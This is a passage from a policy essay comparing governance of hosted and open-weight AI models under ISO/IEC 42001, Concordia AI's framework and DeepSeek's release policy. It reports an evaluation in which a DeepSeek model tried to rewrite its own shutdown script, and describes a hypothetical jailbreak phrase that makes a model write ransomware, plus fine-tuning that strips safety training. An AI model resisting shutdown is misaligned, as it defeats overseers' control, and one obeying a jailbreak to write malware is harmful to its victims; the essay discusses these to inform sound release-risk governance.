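A related control, A.8.3, requires the organisation to give outsiders a way to report harm. This works as well for published weights as for a hosted model, because anyone can write to a reporting address. Outsiders sometimes examine published models quickly. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released it. But one participant in the NIST workshops noted that it is still unclear where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability. A publisher could remove that uncertainty for its own model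 by giving one address for both.

### Changes by the developer and by others

Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to control planned changes and to review the consequences of unintended ones, acting against any harmful effects "as necessary". Every new version a developer publishes is a planned change, so the clause still applies to the developer's own work.

It is less clear whether the clause covers a derivative that someone else makes. An auditor might call it an unintended change because the developer didn't plan it, but clause 8.1 concerns the organisation's own processes, and fine-tuning on a stranger's computer doesn't change them. Even on the broader reading, the developer could only study the derivative, warn people about it and ask platforms to remove it. New derivatives would also keep appearing, because removing a model's safety training can take as little as an afternoon, according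 to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Clause 8.3 has more practical force here because it requires an organisation to review a risk treatment that turns out not to work and update its plan. Suppose a developer relies on training its model to refuse dangerous requests, and versions without the refusals appear within a week of release. The developer then has to revise its plan, and an auditor could object if it relied on the same safeguard for its next model.

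### Corrective action

Clause 10.2 covers nonconformities, which are failures to fulfil a requirement. A dangerous flaw in a model isn't necessarily a nonconformity, because the developer may have carried out every assessment and met all its release criteria before someone invented a new attack. The standard defines requirements to include "generally implied" expectations, so a strict auditor could argue that safe behaviour is among them. But the clause applies most clearly when the developer skipped a test or ignored its own criteria.

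When the clause does apply, the developer must control and correct the failure and deal with its consequences, "as applicable". It must also check whether similar failures exist elsewhere. A developer that hosts its model can correct both the model and the process that let the flaw through. If it has published the weights, it can still correct the process, examine its other models and publish a repaired version, but it can't correct existing copies. Because the clause says "as applicable", the developer can record that limit and still comply.

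### Retirement

ISO/IEC 42001 has no retirement control, so open release cannot defeat one. Annex A mentions decommissioning, which means taking a system permanently out of use, only in A.4.6. That control requires an organisation to document the people and skills it uses for decommissioning, among other tasks. Annex C lists problems with decommissioning as a possible source of risk. The closest guidance is in B.6.2.7, which gives a rollback plan and turning off features as examples of how to manage failures.

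NIST's framework has a separate item on retirement, Govern 1.7, which calls for processes to decommission AI systems safely and without increasing risks. NIST's comparison table, based on the ISO standard's final draft, pairs this item only with the guidance on operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6). In the published standard, that guidance covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support, but not shutting a system down. The table covers deactivating a misbehaving system under another item, Manage 2.4, and pairs that item with four pieces of guidance, including B.6.2.7. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore doesn't explicitly require a retirement plan even for a hosted model, although an organisation's own risk assessment may show that it needs one.

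In their advice on Govern 1.7, Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers that release weights, or whose weights leak, "will in effect be unable to decommission AI systems" that others build with those weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people writing standards on general-purpose AI, lists this as a separate risk source. It also covers both releases and leaks, since the developer loses control of the copies in either case.

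Neither work offers a way to shut down a published model. Barrett and colleagues instead recommend that developers, even those that plan to publish the weights, use a staged release or structured access, which lets people use a model only under conditions the developer controls. Developers can then look for serious problems while they can still withdraw the model.

After publication, a developer can retire its own service, its download page and its support. Barrett and colleagues repeat NIST's advice to plan for systems that depend on the model and for how users will move to a replacement, and a developer can do both. But if the developer takes down the official page, people who still want the model may get unofficial copies that come without the developer's warnings or later fixes. It may be safer to leave the page up with a prominent notice that support has ended.

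### A flaw found twelve weeks after launch

Suppose two developers that have adopted all the relevant controls launch similar coding models on the same day, one as a hosted service and the other as published weights. Twelve weeks later, researchers tell each developer that a short phrase makes its model stop refusing harmful requests and write working ransomware.

| Step | Hosted model | Published weights |
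|---|---|---|
| Receive the report (A.8.3) | The researchers write to the reporting address. | The researchers write to the reporting address. |
| Find out who used the phrase (A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8) | The developer searches its logs and identifies the accounts. | The developer reproduces the flaw on its own copy but has no logs from other copies. |
| Contain the flaw (B.6.2.7) | It blocks the phrase, turns off a feature or restores an earlier version. | It publishes a filter and a warning. Copies without the filter still respond to the phrase. |
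| Repair the model (A.6.2.6, 8.1) | It retrains and tests the model, then replaces it for every user. | It retrains and tests the model, then publishes a new version. Each user decides whether to switch. |
| Inform users (A.8.4) | It writes to account holders once the fix is in place. | It posts a public notice, which attackers can also read. |
| Correct the cause (10.2, if it applies) | It adds a test for such phrases to its release process. | It adds a test for such phrases to its release process. |

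Both developers can receive the report and improve their testing equally well, but they differ most in containment and repair, which would prevent further attacks. If the published model were as popular as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it would have passed eight million downloads by week twelve. Many of those might be repeat downloads, but an attacker needs only one copy.

After release, a publisher depends on its users' cooperation, which it can expect when a flaw harms them but not when it helps them harm others. Suppose the phrase instead made the model put security holes into its users' own software. Many companies running the published weights would install the new version once they heard about the problem, so the notice and the update would work, though more slowly than a host's repair. But someone writing ransomware wants the flawed version and will keep it.

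A year later, an auditor could reasonably find that both developers had followed the clauses. The publisher would have an incident plan, a record of what it did, a tested new version and a better release process, but people would still be using the old version to write ransomware.

### Whether the chosen scope answers the objection

Defenders of the standard can reply that the clauses were never meant to govern other people's copies of a model. Under clause 4.3, an organisation determines the boundaries of its management system, and the requirements apply to its activities within them. Similarly, a bolt manufacturer doesn't lose its ISO 9001 certificate because a customer misuses a bolt.

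Some controls make sense only on this reading. For example, A.9.4 requires an organisation to ensure that people use the AI system as intended. No developer could guarantee this for every user, but the control's objective limits the requirement to the organisation's own use of AI.

An organisation can also leave some of its own AI systems out of the scope of its management system. The software company Graphwise holds a certificate whose scope excludes early-stage AI systems (Graphwise, 2026). This exclusion is legitimate and openly stated on the certificate. But a model developer with the same exclusion might publish the weights of an experimental model that its management system had never covered.

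IBM's certificate for Granite supports the reply, because publishing the weights did not prevent certification. The audit may not have been quite as clean as Gauthier and Leist report. In *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, Le Hors and Leist say only that the audit found no "major" nonconformities, so it may have found minor ones.

The reply therefore shows that a publisher can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, but it leaves unanswered the more important claim that conforming no longer limits the harm a published model can do. If the clauses apply only to the developer's own operations, they don't apply to the copies that might cause the harm, which is the original objection. The comparison with bolts also fails here, because a factory can recall a bad batch and its customers can't copy the bolts they bought.

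If a developer includes publication in its scope, its impact assessment still has to cover the consequences for people and societies outside its operations, and management still has to accept the residual risk. Suppose a developer closes abusive accounts to keep the risk of its hosted model acceptable. It can't count on that measure for the published weights, so their residual risk is higher unless it adds another safeguard.

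No clause explicitly requires a separate calculation for the weights. But a note to clause 6.1.3 allows an organisation to justify exclusions for specific AI systems, so its Statement of Applicability can treat the hosted and published versions differently. If the Statement has only one company-wide entry for monitoring and event logs, an auditor should ask which version it describes.

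## The view that publishing weights needs its own approval rule

A third view is that the most important gap in ISO/IEC 42001 is the lack of an explicit requirement to assess published weights separately. Ordinary risk management relies on controls that developers give up when they publish weights, so supporters of this view want developers to do this separate assessment against a stricter limit and obtain a separate approval before uploading the weights.

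A framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI and an internal policy of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, both from late 2026, set out such a rule in detail. Both require the decision to be made before publication, unlike the management approval in clause 6.1.3. They are weaker on the limit, which depends largely on the developer's judgement.

### Adapting a general framework to weights

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 as a companion to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They went through the general framework's six stages, from identifying risks to governance, and looked for measures that work only while the developer stays in control.

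The biggest problem they found was in how Framework 2.0 treats medium-risk models. It lets a developer deploy such a model with extra safeguards, mainly checks on customers' identities, restrictions on what passes through the programming interface, and oversight of where and how people use the model. None of these works on copies that other people have downloaded, so a developer could approve a model because of safeguards that stop working once it publishes the weights.

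Tse and colleagues restrict their rule to models at or near the frontier in some dangerous capability, because they don't want to burden the many releases that pose little risk. The rule wouldn't cover a small translation model, for example. Someone still has to judge whether a model is close enough to the frontier for the rule to apply, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to judge that it isn't.

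ISO/IEC 42001 does not define "significant change." Tse and colleagues recommend filling this gap with a list of changes that should trigger new tests: changes to training data, later training methods, architecture, tool use and agent capabilities, and the mode of release. Moving a model from a hosted service to a public download would always count as a significant change, even if the service had run for a year without trouble.

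### Four dimensions of risk

Tse and colleagues judge the risk of a release along four dimensions. A model that is good at finding software flaws illustrates each one.

The *deployment environment* is the setting in which the model runs and the constraints that apply to it. A hosted vulnerability finder runs under one company's rules. Once the weights are public, a bank may run it under strict supervision and a hobbyist with no supervision, in countries with different laws.

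The *threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including accidents and misbehaviour by the model itself. Among people, Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on bypass tools made by others; skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it; and well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power rival the developer's. A host can refuse access to some of these people, but anyone can download publicly released weights. They can also build on each other's work. A professional team might remove the refusals from the vulnerability finder and upload the result, and an ordinary user would then only have to download it. The cost of fine-tuning a large model therefore offers less protection than it seems to, since only one group has to pay it. Running the model still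 takes expensive hardware, however.

*Enabling capability* is what the model can do for someone who wants to cause harm when no additional safeguards are in place. A host can assess its system with the filters and monitoring that will be in place when customers use it. Tse and colleagues want a developer that publishes weights to estimate the most capability a well-resourced outsider could extract by fine-tuning. They consider tests under malicious fine-tuning necessary before release.

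*Societal resilience* is a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Fast software patching and mandatory screening of DNA orders both increase it. Open weights can too, because defenders can run the vulnerability finder on their own systems and fix the flaws it finds.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what resilience can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" of whether it does. The dimensions have no scale or units, so this can't be calculated, and two careful teams could disagree about the same test results.

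Tse and colleagues also do not specify whose resilience counts. On their account, the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the resilience of the society that receives it, but published weights reach every society at once. A vulnerability finder might be tolerable where companies patch their software within days but dangerous where hospitals run systems that nobody has updated for ten years. A developer could use the least resilient society as its standard, but this might rule out releasing almost any capable model.

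### The case for a lower limit

The argument for a lower limit follows from the first three dimensions. More people can use published weights, in more settings, and the developer can't stop any of them, so a given capability is more likely to lead to harm. If the acceptable level of harm is the same for both channels, the capability limit has to be lower for weights.

Suppose a developer is willing to host a model that completes up to 60 of 100 hard hacking tasks, because it expects to catch most attackers and close their accounts. It might then refuse to publish the weights of any model that completes more than 40. The gap of 20 tasks would compensate for the controls the developer loses by publishing. Tse and colleagues suggest no such figures, so the developer would choose the size of the gap.

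The lower limit also depends on which version of the model the developer tests. If the score of 40 comes from the model as released, the limit has to allow for what fine-tuning could add. If testers have already fine-tuned the model to attack computers, their score includes much of that effect, and lowering the limit by the full 20 tasks would count it twice. Some reduction would still make sense, because a host can catch misuse after launch and attackers have far longer than testers to improve a model. Tse and colleagues apply the lower threshold to capability "as-released" but also call for worst-case tests, so a developer that adopts their approach has to state which limit applies to which score.

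A critic could object that hosts have less control than this argument requires. Tse and colleagues accept much of this objection. Their case for a higher limit on hosted models depends on the host's internal governance working, so a host that ignores its logs has no good claim to that limit.

They also think limits for weights might rise over time, as outside researchers find threats that the developer missed. That would help with later models but can't justify a higher limit for the first, whose weights would already be public.

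Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, so Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of residual risk are less certain for weights than for a hosted model, and that developers should report the uncertainty. A manager who has to accept the residual risk of releasing weights under clause 6.1.3 should therefore see it estimated as a range, probably a wide one.

### Green, yellow and red zones

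Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a model in the green zone in full, with ordinary safety practices and documentation. A green model must pose a broadly acceptable risk both as released and in the modified versions people could make, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent test.

A yellow model is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that distribute it take further measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give vetted researchers access, limit it to certain uses, or offer it through an API while evaluating the weights.

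A model is red if it crosses a red line, an outcome that Framework 2.0 treats as unacceptable, such as certain kinds of help with biological weapons. The developer must then suspend or postpone the release until it has re-evaluated the model. This is a clearer rule against release than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. If a model turns out to be red after publication, Tse and colleagues can propose only actions by platforms, downstream companies and others who handle the copies.

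Most arguments will probably be about yellow models. Releasing one in stages lowers the risk only if something changes between the stages. Testers might find a flaw that the developer then fixes, or software companies might use early access to patch their products. If nothing changes, the public faces the same risk a few months later.

The most durable safeguard is to remove hazardous material from the training data, which must happen before training. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards afterwards, with no loss of unrelated skills. The protection is incomplete, since someone can supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. A developer that waits until a week before launch to consider publishing the weights can't filter the data without retraining the model. An approval rule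 therefore works best with a checkpoint before training begins, and Tse and colleagues also recommend an analysis at that stage.

They add that the total risk from a series of releases may become unacceptable even when each model adds an acceptable amount, so they ask developers to review periodically whether the limit should change. They require authorisation for a yellow model but let each company decide who gives it.

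Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it helped write a rule that would govern its own releases. Its involvement probably made the framework more practical, but it also let a company with an interest in publishing help decide where the zones begin.

### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on its website on 3 December 2026. The document was gone by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha). The report relied on copies other people had saved and gave no reason for the removal. The public details therefore come mostly from journalists, whose accounts agree on the main points. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* by 程 (2026), for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

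A model on its way to publication goes through these steps:

1. DeepSeek treats the weights and the hosted service as separate channels. Each needs its own approval, so permission to host a model does not extend to its weights.
2. Evaluators test the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
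3. For weights, they run the tests with the service-level safeguards switched off, because downloaders won't have them.
4. They place the model in a tier for each area by comparing it with other companies' models.
5. DeepSeek applies the conditions for that tier. If it finds the residual risk unacceptable, it does not go ahead with the release.

The tiers use two groups of reference models: the strongest models anyone can download at the time, and the leading closed models that customers can use through an API.

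| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; tests without service-level safeguards; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
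| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, recorded internally; approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area and ignores the model's overall ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model that is weaker than its rivals overall could still be L3 for cyberattacks, and the L3 conditions would then apply to its weights. This is sensible because an attacker only needs the model to be good at cyberattacks.

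The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. But this separation doesn't extend to the committee, whose members from the product team may have strong reasons to want a launch.

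The policy draws heavily on Concordia AI's work. DeepSeek takes its red lines from Framework 2.0 and analyses them by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Its reasons for favouring open weights follow the opening of the framework by Tse and colleagues almost phrase for phrase. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models in November. The similarity between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that separate groups have reached the same conclusion.

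### What the tests without safeguards cover

DeepSeek's third step avoids the mistake of approving a chatbot with filters and then publishing the model without them. Removing filters can make a large difference. In Concordia AI's evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Tse and colleagues list risks that open release makes worse, but they left out loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence for including it. The higher rate without filters is at least some evidence, though it comes from only one model.

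However, switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The press accounts describe no test in which DeepSeek's evaluators fine-tune the model to remove those refusals. If the policy has no such test, it doesn't cover the weights as a malicious user would change them, only as people download them, and falls short of what Tse and colleagues call necessary.

Asking what a model tends to do has a similar weakness. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is useful for a hosted model, but anyone who wants a deceptive model can take published weights and train the model to be inclined to deceive, so a reassuring answer should count for less when weights are published.

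### Tiers that move with rivals' models

A model's tier under DeepSeek's rules can change as other developers release models. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in December that matches the leading closed models at cyberattacks. The model is L3, and DeepSeek decides to hold back the weights. When an American company offers a better closed model through its API, the DeepSeek model drops to L2, though it hasn't changed. Once another developer publishes the weights of a stronger model, it drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. Based on the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, the move from L3 to L1 might take little more than half a year.

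A reckless competitor could therefore lower the scrutiny that DeepSeek applies to its own models. If that competitor published a model that crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1, and the L1 conditions don't include a red-line analysis.

DeepSeek could answer that a model weaker than what people can already download adds little risk, which is the reasoning behind judging releases by their marginal risk. It could also answer that the tiers determine only how much scrutiny a model gets, while the red lines set the limit. The red lines describe unacceptable outcomes and don't change when a rival releases something stronger. This second answer is good for L2 and L3 but weaker for L1, where the only protection is the general rule that DeepSeek won't release a model whose residual risk it finds unacceptable.

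The policy makes some allowance for gradual drift. According to 程, when evaluators estimate a risk, they record its severity, likelihood and sources of uncertainty, along with the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to it. A committee that took the cumulative figure seriously could refuse a model that seemed harmless compared with its nearest rival, but an L1 model doesn't need to go to the committee.

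A fixed limit would avoid the problem but could become too strict as other models improve. If DeepSeek had written in 2024 that it would never publish a model above a certain score on a hacking test, it might by now be withholding models weaker than dozens that anyone can download. Tse and colleagues allow for this by letting the threshold rise as society becomes more resilient. That at least ties a higher limit to better defences, whereas DeepSeek's tiers rise whether or not anyone has become safer.

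### A safety margin recorded inside the company

The L3 condition, the strictest part of the policy, reverses the usual presumption by keeping the weights private unless the analysis finds that the remaining risk is far enough from the red line. Yicai Global describes the required record as written and traceable, so DeepSeek staff should later be able to look up what the evaluators concluded.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full margin analyses, as ChinaTechNews reports. Without access to them, outsiders could not tell whether a margin was wide or narrow, or whether the experts wrote the analysis before or after the company chose a launch date.

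DeepSeek does promise to publish a description, called a model card, with each model it releases. The card is to list the risk areas that evaluators covered, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. Outside researchers could then test the published weights and compare their findings with DeepSeek's. But a model that the committee refuses to release gets no card, so the public may never hear of it.

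Developers have good reason to keep part of the analysis private, because a detailed account of how close a model came to helping with a biological weapon could help someone build one. A confidential audit would avoid this risk. If a developer made a policy like DeepSeek's part of a management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001, its auditor could ask for the margin record and compare its date with the date of the upload. The auditor could then check that the company followed its own rule without having to decide whether the margin was wide enough.

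The company can also change the rule. 刘 questions whether AI companies will keep to safety commitments they wrote themselves when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's ethics committee reviews major revisions, but it is an internal body. The summary disappeared a day after publication, which shows how easily a company can remove the text that outsiders would use to hold it to account, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek has dropped the policy.

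DeepSeek may find refusal easier to accept because the committee has options besides shelving a model for good. It can pause the release, switch to another version or remove dangerous capabilities, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the Phoenix news site's technology desk. Alibaba and Tencent have taken the last approach and announced measures to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks, 观察者网 reports. Fine-tuning may bring back a capability that a developer has only suppressed, though it is hard to add one that the model never learned, so the committee would need to run new tests on the altered weights before approving them.

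### Staged release in practice

DeepSeek's policy was days old in early December 2026, too new to have a record of refusals. Z.AI, however, had temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 earlier in the year, citing the risk of dual use, meaning that the same abilities help both defenders and attackers. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

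This account comes from Z.AI's own release statement. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, cite the statement as an example of good practice. It shows that the company was willing to wait, but it doesn't specify a result that would have kept the weights private or whether the partners fine-tuned the model. A company that had always intended to publish could have followed the same stages.

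*Beyond the Binary* proposes a more general version of staged access, in which the openness of a release depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The developer would bear the burden of proof at every tier, while under DeepSeek's approach it does so mainly at L3. The proposal can't stop a release until a company or regulator adopts it.

American developers have addressed the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab published the essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, and Tse and colleagues draw on it to describe how staged release lets developers and defenders watch a model's uptake at each step. They also cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* as a developer's acknowledgement that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. This strengthens the case for a separate approval, because a company that expects to learn little after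 publication has more reason to settle the question beforehand.

The table applies the four tests of a release decision to the rules and to the one completed release.

| Rule or case | Takes effect before publication | Covers modified weights | Limit fixed in advance | Refusal possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Yes | Yes, with malicious fine-tuning | Red lines, but no figure for the margin | Yes, for red models |
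| DeepSeek, L1 | Yes | Filters off, no reported fine-tuning | Moves with the strongest open-weight model | Yes, if DeepSeek finds the risk unacceptable |
| DeepSeek, L2 | Yes | Filters off, no reported fine-tuning | Red lines, applied by expert judgement | Yes, by the committee |
| DeepSeek, L3 | Yes | Filters off, no reported fine-tuning | Red lines and a margin of unstated size | Yes, and the weights stay private by default |
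| GLM-5.3 staged release | Yes | Not reported | None reported | Z.AI delayed the weights, then published them |

### Adding the rule to a management system

A developer can adopt such a rule without waiting for ISO to revise its standard. It could write its own control requiring a named committee to approve each set of weights before upload. The committee would base its decision on tests that include malicious fine-tuning, and would judge the results against a limit dated before the tests began. The developer would list the control in its Statement of Applicability, and clause 8.1 would then oblige it to follow the procedure whenever it planned a release. An auditor who found an upload without an approval could record a failure without arguing about the meaning of "deployment" or "significant change".

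Adopting the rule as a control would give it more force than posting it on a company website, where the company can quickly take it down. The developer could still delete the control later, but it would have to revise its Statement of Applicability, and auditors would probably ask about the change at the next surveillance audit. The rule wouldn't bind developers that never adopted the control or never sought certification. Binding them too would require either a law or a change to the standard that customers or regulators then insist on.

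## The view that release should be judged by the risk it adds and the benefits it brings

DeepSeek's tiers compare a new model with models that already exist. Supporters of a fourth view would base every release decision on that comparison. They ask how much risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools (its marginal risk), and whether the benefits outweigh that risk. They don't regard publishing weights as dangerous in itself, and they think a stricter rule for all open weights would hold back many models that add almost no danger.

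The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that a high-level consensus had emerged that the risks of openness should be evaluated this way. People still disagree about what to compare a model with, and about what happens when successive releases each add a little risk.

### The case against treating openness as a special hazard

*Model Panic*, an essay from the American think tank R Street, asks whether restricting a model controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Its main example is Claude Mythos, which could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few organisations access to the model so that defenders would have a head start. Within weeks, according to R Street, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by running older open-weight models in parallel.

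If the restriction gave defenders only a few extra weeks, it is hard to argue that publishing a similar model would have changed much. But the two firms examined the same code as Mythos, so they may have known where to look. An opponent could also point out that the substitutes were open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

The argument has a long history in computer security, where researchers have published tools that help both attackers and defenders. Many attackers would get such tools even if researchers didn't publish them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) cites the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus that the benefits to defenders outweigh the harms.

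A release could lower the total risk if it drew users away from a riskier model. Hedlin argues that American developers should publish safer open-weight models because the world will otherwise rely on more dangerous Chinese ones. The argument is plausible for businesses choosing a model to build on, but an attacker can still use whichever model has the fewest safeguards.

### Marginal risk in six steps

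In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a method based on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst works through six steps for one kind of misuse at a time. The table shows the two cases they analysed in February 2024.

| Step | Finding software vulnerabilities automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
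|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat | Attackers range from lone hackers to states. | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know. |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already produce such images. One bot made more than 100,000. |
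| 3. Describe the existing defences | Companies layer their defences and pay people who report flaws. | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices. |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | There was no known case of attackers succeeding with open models. | People can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and non-experts can use the result. Several incidents had already caused harm. |
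| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better. | Platforms can remove specialised models, but the general ones have spread too far. |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models don't upset the balance. | Misuse of existing models will continue even if later ones have strong safeguards. |
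| Added risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The method's main strength is that it gives different answers for different threats, even though nobody can recall the weights in either case. It also shows where an answer could become outdated. The low rating for vulnerability detection depended on the balance between attackers and defenders staying roughly stable as models improved. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. A developer repeating the analysis now could no longer say at step 4 that it knew of no evidence.

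Step 4 also lets the analyst choose the comparison. Suppose a developer's new model is slightly better at writing fraudulent emails than the best model people can already download. Publishing the new model's weights adds little risk beyond what the downloadable model poses, but it may add a good deal more compared with hosting the new model behind filters. Kapoor and colleagues allow both comparisons, and they warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, because people get past its safeguards too. An honest analysis would therefore report both results.

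When they applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six. This didn't make those six studies wrong, but on their own they are not enough to show either that release adds risk or that the added risk is small.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete one for release decisions. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it leaves out both the downsides of withholding a model and dangers that nobody has thought of. The last omission matters most for open weights, because a developer is less able to respond to an unexpected danger after releasing the weights than when it hosts the model itself. The framework also sets no limit on risk and gives nobody the authority to refuse a release, so a developer would have to add both before using it to make a release decision.

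### The benefits of open weights

Supporters claim benefits for safety as well as business. François and colleagues report on a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco, where more than 45 researchers and practitioners discussed how openness could help. They concluded that it can improve safety through independent scrutiny, safeguards that many groups develop separately, and oversight from a wider range of cultures.

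Some of this scrutiny is impossible through a hosted service. For example, evaluators who want to measure how well a model separates harmful from harmless text may need its probability scores, which many hosted services don't provide. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Weights also let others repeat an experiment after a company has retired its hosted model. But they don't reveal the training data, so researchers need more than the weights to trace a bias to its origin.

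Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own servers to search its software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. The hospital can also keep working when a provider withdraws a service, as happened when Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were offline for 18 days.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter whose signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, adds that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Open weights spread power among more developers, but Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open base models, one flaw spreads to all of them.

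Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or products that become more valuable as open models spread. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But the letter describes the benefits without measuring them. A fair comparison would also count only the marginal benefit, which is what people couldn't get from a hosted service or from access for vetted researchers. The hospital's privacy benefit would count in full, but a company that only wants a cheap chatbot might do almost as well with a hosted one.

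### Whom a delay holds back

Withholding a model protects people only if it delays attackers more than defenders. Commey (2026) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. When a developer restricts access, each group must find an adequate substitute, for instance by stealing the weights, training a model on a hosted model's outputs, or waiting for a rival's release. Commey assumes that group *i* finds one at a constant rate λᵢ per year, so its average wait is 1/λᵢ years.

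Immediate release removes the wait. If the model's usefulness to the group is *q*ᵢ, the capability that release adds by time *t* is that usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would still be waiting:

*q*ᵢ × e^(−λᵢ*t*)

In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, release has therefore added about 39% of the model's full usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. On these figures, withholding the model takes more capability from defenders than from the attackers it is meant to hinder.

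The result is different for opportunistic attackers, who wouldn't steal weights or train a substitute. Their rate is therefore close to zero, and release gives them nearly the full benefit. Commey also includes a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights after release. The model compares four policies: hosted access, a head start for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and the results depend strongly on the range of values Commey allows. Because the rates are assumptions, the model can't be used to decide whether any real developer should publish.

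In a staged release, the selected defenders have to install their protections before the public release and before attackers find a substitute for the model. If software companies need three months to patch their products but get only one month of early access, the staged release mostly just delays access for everyone else.

### How the view fits ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 easily accommodates this view. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty" and notes that the effect can be "positive or negative". An organisation must determine opportunities as well as risks under clause 6.1.1, and identify risks that "aid or prevent" its AI objectives under clause 6.1.2. A developer whose objectives include supporting safety research could record the research that a release would make possible alongside the misuse it might enable.

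The developer could also base its risk criteria on added risk. For example, it might release a model only if testers' success rate on a set of hacking tasks is no more than a stated amount higher than with the best existing open-weight model. An auditor could check this rule as easily as any other.

Under the standard, effects are positive if they serve the organisation's own objectives, which may include market share. The standard doesn't specify how to weigh a gain for the company against harm to people outside it. Clause 6.1.2 does require the developer to assess consequences for individuals and societies, so the developer can't leave that harm out of its records. Even if the marginal risk is small, clause 6.1.3 still requires management to accept the residual risk. The clause doesn't mention a baseline, and a manager shown only the added risk might accept a release without learning how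 high the total risk already was.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Judging what a release adds requires a current baseline. The most detailed one for cyberattacks comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, giving each five attempts per task on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

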